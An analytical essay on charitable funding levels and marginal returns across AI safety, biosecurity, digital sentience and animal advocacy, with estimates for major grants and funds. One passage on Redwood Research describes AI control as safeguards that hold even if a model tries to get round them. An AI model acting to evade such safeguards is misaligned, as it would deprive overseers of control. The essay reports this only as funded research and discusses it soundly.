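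The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with AI companies, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind publishes a budget for its work on AI welfare. In 2023 a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic cost an estimated $600,000 a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, five people working on AI welfare would cost $3 million a year, which could be as much as all the philanthropic money in the field.

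The total for 2026 may be considerably higher. Longview Philanthropy closed another call for proposals in July, with typical grants of between $50,000 and $2 million and research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year. It did not state an overall budget, and the grant sizes vary too widely to estimate one, since ten typical grants could total anywhere from $500,000 to $20 million. The Digital Minds Newsletter also reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, now appears willing to fund digital minds work that Coefficient Giving recommends.

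### Longtermist animal advocacy

Funding for longtermist animal advocacy is hard to total because it is defined by the donor's reason for giving. Two donors might each give $10,000 to the same campaign against speciesism, one to help animals alive now and the other to help beings who might exist in a thousand years. Grant databases sort by activity or recipient, so they cannot separate the two gifts.

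Total spending on animal welfare is an upper limit on funding for moral circle work. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so Moore's estimate that animal welfare receives 10 per cent implies about $100 million. Much of that money funds efforts to persuade companies to improve conditions for farm animals. Such reforms may change how people see animals in the long run, but the grantmakers did not choose most of them for that purpose. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, directed a further $5 million to $10 million.

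Very little funding is explicitly labelled as long-term. The clearest candidate is the 2026 animal welfare round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a fund whose stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Manifund reports that the fund expects to award between $2 million and $4 million in the round. It had not announced any grants by the start of November, so it is not yet clear how many of the projects aim at the far future. Macroscopic also supports animal welfare but does not publish how much it gives in total.

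A reasonable guess is that moral circle work with an explicit far-future aim receives a few million dollars a year. A donor who believes that ordinary farm animal campaigns also widen the moral circle could defend a figure twenty or thirty times as large. Anthis's 2018 figures for moral circle work raised the same problem.

### Commitments and unpublished grants

Multi-year commitments considerably inflate the recent totals. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million for a three-year renewal of Epoch AI's funding. Spread evenly, the two grants provide about $58 million in the first year and leave about $80 million for later years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, presumably also covers several years. If it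 covers four, about $200 million of the three grants, a fifth of the expected 2026 total, will fund work after the first year.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in earlier years. In 2021, for example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, received a five-year grant of $11 million. Old commitments therefore pay for part of this year's work, but when commitments are growing fast, the old ones are too small to make up the difference. If every grant lasted three years, with equal spending in each, Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168 million, $351 million and $1,000 million would produce about $506 million of spending in 2026, roughly half of the headline figure.

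Pooled funds add another delay. In its first nine months, to September 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million. Counting gifts to the fund would therefore give almost twice the total that counting its grants would, and including both would count some of the money twice.

Manifund warns of double counting but does not expect it to change the overall picture. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that receives money from Coefficient Giving, expects to grant $11 million in 2026, and Manifund's own platform expects to grant about $8 million. Removing both rows would lower the 2026 total by only 1 per cent.

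Unpublished grants matter far more. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public records for the two funds that Manifund uses showed $409 million of grants for 2025 and $287 million for 2026. The lower 2026 figure does not show that funding fell, because Coefficient Giving had committed more than $287 million in August alone, and the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research were missing from the records. According to a comment on the data Jacco compiled, the public records may also have lacked up to half of the 2025 grants for catastrophic risks when Jacco used them.

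Even for a completed year, the right figure depends on what is counted. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 covers technical work, security and field-building. Manifund's $409 million covers all public grants from two funds, one of which supports work on catastrophic risks in general. Based on Moore's estimated share, spending on all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, was about $500 million. These figures are compatible, but comparing $351 million for one year with $500 million for the next would show growth that came only from the change in scope.

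The Navigation Fund once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but the plan seems not to have materialised, and the statement is no longer on its website. Manifund does not count this money.

Much of the funding record still rests on estimates. In Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, the compilers estimate totals for funders that don't report their donations, and software assigns most of the cause-area labels. The AI safety funding it listed rose from $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026 to $3.5 billion by November, partly because coverage had improved. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database includes many animal welfare grants only because they came with data copied from other sources, so it can't supply the missing total for animal advocacy.

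The returns formula can use the stock of past spending instead of annual spending, and Trace gives a rough figure for that stock in AI safety. The giving that funders expect for 2026 equals about half of the total in the database, whose dated grants go back to 2007. The recent rise is therefore large even relative to the stock, which changes more slowly than annual spending.

### Companies and governments

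The totals also leave out safety work that AI companies fund internally. In 2023 the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost an estimated $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate is based on guesses about team size multiplied by typical salaries, then doubled to cover overheads. Including it would raise the 2023 total for AI safety from $80 million to about $112 million. The companies have grown a lot since then, but no comparable estimate exists for 2025 or 2026.

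Governments may spend more than either. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than the three large grantmakers gave that year. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Coefficient Giving. More recently, the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund, which leaves the pledge out of its totals.

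A company's spending on its safety team belongs in x, the field's funding in the returns formula, if the team does research that a nonprofit would otherwise have done, because that uses up an opportunity just as a grant would. Spending that only makes the company's current products more reliable should be left out, since it leaves philanthropists' best opportunities open. Companies probably do some of both, so the philanthropic total for AI safety likely understates x.

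### How the ratio has changed

The comparison between AI safety and biosecurity is the most reliable, because Coefficient Giving counts both. For every dollar it committed to biosecurity, it committed $5.60 to AI safety in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025. If biosecurity grants continued through 2026 at their pace up to September, they would reach about $225 million, and the AI safety figure would be about $4.40 per biosecurity dollar. Biosecurity funding has kept up with AI safety funding, so diminishing returns alone give a donor little reason to favour biosecurity more than she did in 2024.

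For digital sentience the uncertainty is much larger. If "low millions" means between $2 million and $5 million, AI safety received between 70 and 280 times as much in 2025:

351 ÷ 5 ≈ 70 and 566 ÷ 2 ≈ 280

No one has published a figure for digital sentience funding in 2023. Assuming the field received between $500,000 and $2 million that year, the $80 million for AI safety was 40 to 160 times as much. The ranges overlap so widely that the ratio could have doubled, stayed the same or fallen.

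The three grantmakers that gave AI safety $80 million in 2023 gave it about $380 million in 2025, nearly five times as much. This probably overstates the growth, because the 2023 figure leaves out some of the work that Coefficient Giving now includes. Digital sentience funding would have grown at the same rate if it rose from about $630,000 in 2023 to $3 million in 2025. This is quite possible, since the field's first large funding call opened in 2025.

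AI safety funding is set to roughly triple again in 2026. To grow at the same rate, digital sentience funding would need to reach $6 million to $15 million. Longview could supply most of that with a handful of grants near the top of its usual range. If digital sentience funding stayed flat, AI safety would receive 200 to 900 times as much. The dollar gap between the two fields has certainly widened, from about $80 million in 2023 to at least $345 million in 2025.

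Animal welfare grants as a whole fell behind longtermist grants, at least between 2022 and 2024. Both fell, but longtermist grants fell less, so the ratio of longtermist to animal welfare grants rose by about 13 per cent. Coefficient Giving is increasing its farm animal grants significantly in 2026, but does not say by how much. No trend can be identified for work with an explicit far-future aim, because there is no total for either the early or the recent years.

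The short argument for moral circle work relies on the claim that the field has stayed small while AI safety has grown. Digital sentience work is small, but it may have grown just as fast from almost nothing. If so, the growth in safety funding has not made digital sentience work more attractive relative to AI safety, and any argument based on the relative size of the two fields was about as strong in 2023 as it is now.

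On the 2025 figures and with logarithmic returns, the next dollar does more good in digital sentience than in AI safety unless AI safety's k (its combined importance and tractability) is at least 70 to 280 times that of digital sentience. If marginal returns fall only with the square root of funding, the threshold is about 8 to 17 times.

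## What more money would buy in AI safety and biosecurity

A field that has grown quickly may still have excellent unfunded projects. Room for more funding is the amount a field could still spend on projects that meet a stated standard of value, which funders call a bar. To estimate it, a funder ranks the unfunded projects by expected good per dollar, sets a bar and adds up the cost of the projects that meet it. The list below is an invented example.

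| Unfunded project | Cost | Good per million dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audits of AI companies | $5 million | 12 | $5 million |
| Software that monitors AI agents | $10 million | 9 | $15 million |
| More places on a research fellowship | $15 million | 7 | $30 million |
| Computing time for a university laboratory | $30 million | 5 | $60 million |
| A national advertising campaign | $100 million | 2 | $160 million |

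If a funder's bar is 8 units of good per million dollars, the field has room for another $15 million. At a bar of 4, it has room for another $60 million, and at a bar of 1, another $160 million. Two funders who agree about the value of every project can therefore disagree about whether the field needs more money, because they set different bars.

The donor's own standard is the good her million would do elsewhere. If she expects 6 units of good from digital sentience work, AI safety has room for $30 million by that standard. She should give to digital sentience instead once other funders have paid for the first three projects.

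A funder who adds up the costs of the proposals on a real list may overstate the room for more funding, because two proposals may depend on hiring the same engineer. She may also understate it by leaving out good projects that nobody has proposed yet.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, shows donors what their money would buy at different levels of fundraising. The fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average score passed a threshold. They ranked six months of applications by score, added up the costs starting with the highest-scoring, and blended real applications into fictional ones to illustrate each level.

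| Raised for six months | Threshold | A grant that this level would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | Four months of a vital senior contractor's work at a leading safety organisation, $40,000 |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year's research on a new way to interpret AI models, $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' work on safety evaluations by a recent graduate, $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Communications training for staff of longtermist organisations, $58,000 |
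| $10 million | below 2.0 | A student's trip to present a paper the managers thought not very impactful, $2,000 |

The threshold had been 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because donations had fallen and there were more and better applications. These scores do not measure how fast returns fell, since the managers used them mainly to judge whether an application would pass and scored the clear cases loosely. One of the fictional grants at the $1 million level would have let a former research manager explore independent research, possibly on digital sentience, so the managers evidently did not rank that subject below all AI safety work.

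With $10 million, the fund would have nearly reached the bottom of its ranked list of applications. Yet Coefficient Giving committed 35 times that amount to AI safety in August 2026. Both can be true because the fund's list included only small, early-stage projects that had applied to it. The managers also assumed that more money would not attract better applications, though they said that with $10 million they might look for better projects themselves. A ranking of existing applications can therefore greatly understate how much more money a field could use when funders help create new organisations.

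The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, which hosted it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explained that other funders now ran large programmes for similar grants, that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do, and that unusual grants created legal risks for the host organisation. He did not mention any shortage of good projects. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

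The new fund's grants are typically below $150,000, and EA Funds believes the fund could spend several times its starting balance of about $1 million. The donor's $1 million would fit within that estimate and pay for about seven projects at $150,000 each.

Other routes for smaller donors have narrowed. Longview has closed a public fund that raised money from more than 2,000 people. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running the fund well took sustained attention and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which directs donations to funds it has evaluated, approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation in 2026. Much of the money it receives from October onwards will be held until 2027, even if good projects need it now.

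### Grants that the largest funder leaves to others

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organisation could typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, its main source of money. This suggests that small donors are not limited to grants the largest funder has turned down as not good enough.

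The gap arises because Good Ventures does not fund every opportunity above its own bar. Suppose it funds everything it is willing to support that does at least 5 units of good per million dollars, but declines a conservative policy group that would do 15 because the group is a poor fit. An outside donor who supports the group would then do three times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures does at its margin.

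Who gives the money can also affect what it achieves. A right-of-centre group gains influence from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European donors. Many grantees also want to limit the share of their budget that comes from any one funder. If the policy group would accept Good Ventures money only when someone else matched it, an outside donor's million would bring in a second million from Good Ventures. The two million would do 30 units of good. Good Ventures' million would otherwise have done 5, so the outside donor adds 25 units, five times Good Ventures' marginal value.

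Coefficient Giving also expects other funders to correct its mistakes. It admits it was slow to expand technical safety work as AI advanced, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of that work. The post contains no calculation behind the 2–5 times figure. It also invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, so the estimate is part of a fundraising pitch.

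The estimate predates the large funding increase of 2026. Extra money from Good Ventures lowers the value of its marginal grant, which raises the ratio, while extra money from other donors lowers the ratio by using up the opportunities that Good Ventures leaves open. Other funders gave about $160 million in 2025 and may give $400 million to $500 million in 2026, so both sources of funding have grown about threefold. If returns fall at similar rates in each, the ratio should be about the same as before.

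Later evidence is mixed. In comments on a May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker still described other donors' money as scarcer than Coefficient Giving's own. But the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant that year agreed to start with it as the only funder, so the wish for several funders does not limit every group.

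The ratio could even rise without the donor's gift doing any more good. If the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant fell from 5 units to 3 while the policy group still offered 15, the ratio would go from 3 to 5. To compare AI safety with digital sentience, she needs an estimate of what her gift itself would achieve.

With logarithmic returns and 2025 budgets, the break-even ratio of AI safety's k to digital sentience's was 70 to 280. For a donor whose safety grants are 2–5 times as good as the field's marginal grant, the ratio falls to between 14 and 140, unless she can find similarly overlooked grants in digital sentience.

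### What the largest grants of 2026 pay for

Resolution, a nonprofit that was granted up to $160 million, works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, using AI systems for part of the reasoning. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June, a month before the grant became public. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation will receive $108 million in any case and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. It plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic rates. It went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks.

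Resolution's founders were already working on alignment. According to the organisation, they came from Timaeus, a research group, and from the British government's AI Security Institute, where the alignment team had run a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The programme had £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 awards. The new grant therefore pays partly for people who would have done safety research anyway. Its value depends on how much more they can achieve together, with more computing power and new colleagues.

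Redwood Research will use its $70 million to expand. The laboratory is known for work on AI control, which means safeguards that still hold if a model tries to get round them. Coefficient Giving had already called AI control one of the most promising ways to reduce catastrophic risk.

Epoch AI is using $68 million over three years to roughly triple its capacity and add research on the economics of AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. That is 2.7 times Coefficient Giving's April 2025 grant of $8.5 million, so if the earlier grant covered a year, funding is growing about as fast as capacity. Epoch's work has apparently not become much more expensive, though the figures do not show how useful the additional work will be.

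Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians received the fastest of these grants. Coefficient Giving approved the initial $10 million twelve days after its staff first spoke to him.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller award, which came mainly from five funders. The safety laboratory planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, open a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows a year.

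### Whether the bar has fallen

Coefficient Giving regards its larger budget as a sign that it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but it could also have spent more by lowering its bar for funding. The speed of the new grants does not show whether it did. Coefficient Giving cut steps especially for proposals clearly above the bar, and there would be more of these whether proposals had improved or the bar had dropped.

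There are good reasons to think opportunities have improved. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that better AI systems had given safety researchers useful tools, while progress in AI had drawn in qualified researchers and increased political interest. The founders of Resolution think AI systems have only now become good enough to advance alignment theory. Julian Hazell, describing his time as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said his team tripled its grants in a year while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed "about the same", according to the blog The Counterfactual. The team was judging its own grants, so the claim would need outside checking to count as strong evidence, and it also predates most of the 2026 increase.

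Other changes suggest a lower bar for funding. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to consider bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, and the last million in a large grant probably does less good than the first. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to be ready for money that may arrive later, which could justify grants that achieve less at once.

The two explanations can both be true, as the charity evaluator GiveWell has found in global health. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times a fixed benchmark because it expected more money. Its grants were on course to rise from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026, but it attributed only about $90 million of the increase to the lower bar. The other 85 per cent or so came from doubling its research team in two years,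 looking for bigger grants and finding urgent gaps left by cuts to foreign aid.

Coefficient Giving has pledged $1 billion to GiveWell's grants, so both increases come partly from the same money. If Coefficient Giving tries to make its last dollar do equal good in every cause, its AI safety bar may also have fallen by about a quarter, which would make a small field only a third more attractive relative to AI safety. If returns were logarithmic and opportunities had not changed, sixfold growth would have lowered the bar by more than four-fifths. The estimate of a quarter is a guess, because Coefficient Giving may not compare such different causes so precisely, but it is a more plausible starting point than a calculation that assumes no new opportunities.

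Coefficient Giving still turns down useful work. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that could spend an extra $10 million in ways that would do more good than harm. The grantmaker who replied did not generally dispute this. He said that some organisations could do good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's required return, and that others were waiting for staff to assess them. His reply is more informative than a funder's enthusiasm about its own grants, because it indicates that the required return was still well above zero in May 2026.

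Coefficient Giving could test how far its funding bar has moved by asking the same assessors to score the weakest grants it approved in 2024 and in 2026 without telling them the dates. It could also reassess proposals it rejected in 2024. If many would pass today with the same plan, cost and expected benefits, the bar has fallen. If the additional grants went mostly to projects that nobody could have run in 2024, opportunities have improved. Similarly, if Resolution cannot hire enough people to qualify for its conditional $52 million grant, it had less room for more funding than the size of the grant suggested.

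Outsiders could follow a funder's standards more easily if the funder regularly described the grants it nearly made. The Long-Term Future Fund published a second set of examples in November 2023 and a third, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a year later. Its successor plans to start publishing quarterly reports before the end of 2026, with examples of what it funds and why.

Nearly all the evidence on what more money would buy in AI safety comes from people with an interest in the answer. Funders want to recruit staff and co-funders, and grantees want their next grant. Independent opinion is hard to find and often casual. For example, a commenter on Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* expected high marginal value from its Frontier AI Fund and felt "only barely positive" about its Digital Sentience Fund, but admitted they hadn't looked into the second fund properly.

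### Proposals for spending billions

Some people think AI safety will soon have far more money than its existing organisations can use. The plan in The Counterfactual argues that a few thousand specialists cannot absorb billions in research funding, and proposes spending the money on mass media and politics, where large industries already exist. AI companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, by the author's count, while the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, spent $310,000.

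The plan would pay for films, national advertising, polling, coalitions of existing campaign groups and support for sympathetic politicians. Its author thinks most Americans already favour safety rules but rarely base their votes on them. In a Yale poll in spring 2026, 24 per cent of voters named AI as a priority, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living.

Advertising can absorb a billion dollars, which would buy 50 minutes of Super Bowl advertising at the plan's price of $10 million for 30 seconds. But room for more funding includes only spending that meets the bar, and the plan does not estimate how many votes or laws a dollar would change. Its main example, a documentary about AI risk, sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas despite an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews. The author blames poor distribution and points to a Netflix documentary about social media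 that reached 100 million households. Wider distribution would probably have helped, but audience size alone does not show that a film changed policy.

The plan was written for an essay contest about how to run the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation also could not legally fund all of it, because American charities may not pay for election campaigns. Donors would have to fund that part themselves or through other kinds of organisation.

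The plan also includes salaries of $500,000 to $1 million to attract senior researchers from AI companies. A thousand of them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion a year. This could be good value if they would otherwise have made AI more powerful without making it safer. But if safety organisations had to raise everyone's pay to match, much of the money would go to people already doing the work. Computing clusters are easier to expand, if researchers have enough worthwhile experiments to run. Under the plan, any remaining money would go to an endowment and billion-dollar prizes for solving major technical problems. A prize pays out only if someone succeeds, so a large pledge might sit unspent for years.

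One reader of the post objected that alignment research would at best make AI serve its profit-seeking creators, and that the public would have little say in how anyone spent the money. Another liked the plan and suggested asking a funder for $1 million to run trials and focus groups, then proposing a $100 million campaign six months later. The donor could pay for the first step herself, and the results would help larger funders decide whether to support a campaign. Parikh doubts that a lack of time to evaluate grants is the main obstacle to spending billions well. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing post, he gave more weight to the community's ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked.

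### Room for more funding in biosecurity

The Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds says its staff currently see fewer opportunities in the rest of the field and have limited expertise in it.

The new fund's decision is weak evidence about biosecurity as a whole. The fund looks for new projects that need small sums and does not expect to make grants above about $1 million. It would have to make 1,000 grants of $150,000 to match what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity between January and September 2026. Large programmes could still have plenty of room for more funding even if there are few small projects that suit generalist grantmakers.

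Some of those programmes can grow by repeating work that people already know how to do. A team that sequences wastewater in one city mainly needs equipment, laboratory time and trained technicians to extend the service to another. Returns would still diminish, since a sensible planner would start with the cities where a new pathogen is most likely to arrive, but this work depends less on new ideas than alignment research does. Projects can also be very small. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 examples included $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity research team and $15,000 to bring 10 to 20 materials engineers to a conference on reducing biological risks. Some of the fund's managers and advisers would have funded no biosecurity work on the tightest budget.

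Advances in AI may have raised the value of biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. Within months, leading models had reached some of those capabilities.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has also grown fivefold since 2024. Under logarithmic returns, that alone would cut the value of the next dollar by 80 per cent. If the higher risk also made each project five times as beneficial, the next dollar would be worth as much as before. The two changes probably do not offset each other exactly, because models had passed only some of the tests and most epidemics would not threaten civilisation.

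The donor has less information about biosecurity than about AI safety, because Coefficient Giving's account of its 2026 grants describes several AI safety projects but gives only totals for biosecurity. Before she gives to a monitoring programme, she should ask which cities it would add with her million and how much sooner it would expect to detect an outbreak.

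## What more money would buy in digital sentience and longtermist animal advocacy

If philanthropists gave between $2 million and $5 million to digital sentience work in 2025, another $1 million would have raised the total by 20 to 50 per cent. That $1 million is about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. One donor can therefore change what the digital sentience field does, provided someone is ready to spend the money well.

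### What digital sentience grants pay for

Longview Philanthropy offered three kinds of funding in its 2026 call for proposals. Project grants, typically up to $2 million, can start a new organisation or add a programme to an existing one. Research fellowships pay scholars $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. Career development fellowships give people a living stipend for a few months to a year while they move into the field. Longview's examples include a civil servant who wants to study policy options and a founder who spends a year working out which organisation to start.

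A university fellow with a salary of $100,000 also receives benefits and a research budget of $10,000. If the benefits add 25 per cent to the salary, a million dollars buys about seven years of research. *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from Eleos AI Research, the nonprofit that interviews Claude about its welfare, offers $201,634 to $428,982 a year to people who have led published experiments in machine learning. With the same allowance for benefits, a million dollars pays for only two to four years of their work. Spending on digital sentience could thus grow quickly as the field hires more machine learning researchers, even if the number of people working in it grows slowly.

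Longview sees an urgent need for research on what would make an AI system's experiences good or bad, if it has any. It also wants research on how reliable a model's self-reports are. A researcher could, for example, alter a model's internal activity and check whether its description of its own state changes to match. An accurate description would not prove that the model feels anything, but an inaccurate one would be a reason to give its other reports less weight. Applicants can also propose tests of existing welfare measures, such as the feature that lets Claude end a conversation, and check them for unintended risks. Longview is less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind.

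The Digital Sentience Consortium offered the same three kinds of support in 2025. Its organisers saw no established way to train for this work, so they decided to back a variety of approaches and see which succeeded. Freitas-Groff, who leads Longview's work on digital minds, wrote in *New funding opportunity on digital minds from Longview* that he was looking for much the same things in 2026.

Longview thinks there should be at least ten times as much research on which features are associated with sentience and whether AI systems have them. It also says the main obstacle to progress is how few people work in the field. Both can be true because a tenfold increase in funding can be justified even if the field couldn't spend it all next year. The best evidence of how much it could spend immediately is the $2.5 million of approved projects left unfunded after the 2025 round, because those projects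 already had applicants, plans and budgets.

### Budgets and stated gaps

Eleos had an operating budget of only around $300,000 in 2024, according to *Eleos AI Research Inc*, an entry in Impala's database of charities. That is less than the top salary Eleos now advertises. In 2025 it announced hires from OpenAI and the University of Oxford, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, and it has since appointed a chief scientist. Its current budget must be several times larger. Eleos also needs non-scientists. It is seeking generalists to run events such as a workshop on AI welfare for legal experts, according to *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, MATS's page about a placement on a research training programme.

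New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy studies the moral, legal and political status of nonhumans. In March 2026 it was hiring a part-time research scholar and a full-time researcher to manage its projects (Digital Minds Newsletter, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*). Sentience Institute, which Anthis co-founded, has moved most of its attention from animals to digital minds. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) describes a national survey that found moral concern for AI welfare rose between 2021 and 2023, and a study of how people perceive the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. Pauketat asks donors to help "keep the (virtual) lights on", which suggests that a gift might preserve existing work instead of adding to it. Neither organisation appears to have published an estimate of its funding gap.

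Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, puts the room for more funding in its worldview investigations team at $2 million for 2026 (*2026 Funding Opportunities*, 2025). The team would divide that money between work on digital consciousness, the attitudes of AI systems to risk, and comparisons between causes, according to Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results*. If digital consciousness received a third, it would get about $670,000.

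The $2 million for this one team is probably a loose estimate. Rethink Priorities also wrote that it could productively use at least $9.3 million across all its main areas, which is only $1.8 million more than its core budget of $7.5 million.

The team spent some of its past funding on the Digital Consciousness Model, which scores AI systems on more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 competing theories of consciousness. Current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot and far below humans. The results depend on which theories the researchers include and how they weight them, so the model is more useful for tracking changes between AI systems than for deciding whether any of them is conscious.

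### The 2024 debate about scale

In 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether AI welfare should be a priority for the community. The organisers defined a priority as a cause that receives at least 5 per cent of unrestricted money and talent.

One critic calculated that 5 per cent of all effective altruism funding would be about $49 million a year, based on an estimated total of $980.8 million in 2023. That is nearly as much as the $54 million that animal welfare received. He also calculated that 5 per cent of the people who had made a lifetime pledge to give to charity would be about 449. Another participant objected that many people who pledge would never work directly on any cause. About 1,300 people worked in effective altruism organisations, and 5 per cent of them would be around 67.

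Dividing $49 million among 67 people gives about $730,000 each, more than the estimated $600,000 cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023. The sum is high because much of the community's money buys goods such as malaria nets, which a small staff can order in bulk. Digital sentience work doesn't involve similar purchases, so 5 per cent of the money would be far too much for 5 per cent of the workers.

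A supporter of AI welfare work agreed that the field could not absorb $50 million a year because it lacked trained people and a clear strategy. Spending that much over the next few years could easily have made things worse, for instance if funders rushed to pay for a public campaign on behalf of AI systems before anyone knew what to ask for. The supporter also thought the field might attract donors from outside effective altruism and should not rely on money that would otherwise go to the community's other causes.

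Another participant suggested spending $5 million to $10 million in the first year and having about 45 people at work by the middle of the second. That comes to between $110,000 and $220,000 per person, roughly the cost of a well-paid fellow or a junior scientist at Eleos. Spending and staff would then grow only as good opportunities appeared, until they reached 5 per cent. The critic accepted that growth could be gradual, and said he would be happy for money to go to a couple of the field's established researchers.

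If Birnbaum's guesses are right, the field now has close to the proposed number of people but probably not the proposed budget. Routes into the field have also improved. MATS and two other mentoring programmes, SPAR and the Future Impact Group, now take on projects about digital minds. Lucius Caviola has started Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies how society might respond to digital minds, and Cameron Berg has founded Reciprocal Research to run experiments on AI consciousness. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* offered 15 people a fully funded week in Cambridge in August 2026. A week is too short to train a researcher, but a funder with $10 million would now have more organisations and applicants to choose from than in 2024.

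### Good Ventures' decision and its reversal

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, announced that it would stop funding a handful of small areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and would not enter new ones by default. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

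Digital sentience was mainly an area that Good Ventures declined to enter. In *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that his staff had wanted to start exploring research on the moral status of digital minds, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He asked interested donors to get in touch. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, a respondent from Rethink Priorities estimated that the organisation had also lost significant funding for its existing digital sentience work, though he called the estimate speculative. It had replaced some of the money but had no long-term commitments.

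Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments on Berger's post. He said that every unusual area took up some of his limited time and energy. He also thought that work on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. Another commenter replied that a community trying to control AI systems would have strayed from its purpose if it did not ask whether those systems mattered morally. The commenter added that such unusual interests had attracted several of the community's other large donors.

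On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding digital minds work that his staff recommended. They had not yet decided where it would fit or whether to invite applications.

The change probably makes other donors' gifts to the field's strongest projects less valuable. Suppose a project would do 12 units of good per million dollars, and Good Ventures' weakest AI safety grants do 5. While Good Ventures refused to fund the project, an outside donor's million added 12 units. If there is now an even chance that Good Ventures would fund it anyway, her million adds 8.5 units on average, because half the time it frees Good Ventures' money for a grant that does 5. She can do better by funding work that Good Ventures is unlikely to consider, or a pilot that its staff could later expand.

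The 2024 decision also covered wild animals, and Berger's update did not mention them. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and promotes research on wild animal welfare, says individual donors now play an unusually large part in sustaining the field. A gift there is less likely to replace money Good Ventures would otherwise have given, although that alone does not make the work valuable.

### What animal advocates say they could use

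Few animal groups state their funding needs in terms of the far future. The closest evidence comes from wild animal welfare groups, which work on animals that other advocates mostly neglect. In *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*, Katz and colleagues (2026) estimate that five of these groups could together use $3.16 million more than they already expected for 2027 to strengthen their current plans, or $8.23 million more to adopt more ambitious ones.

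The five groups counted a project only if it would be at least 75 per cent as cost-effective as their own best programme, so each group applied a different standard. If a group's best programme does 4 units of good per million dollars, the group can count projects that do 3. A donor who expects 6 units per million dollars from AI safety would not fund those projects.

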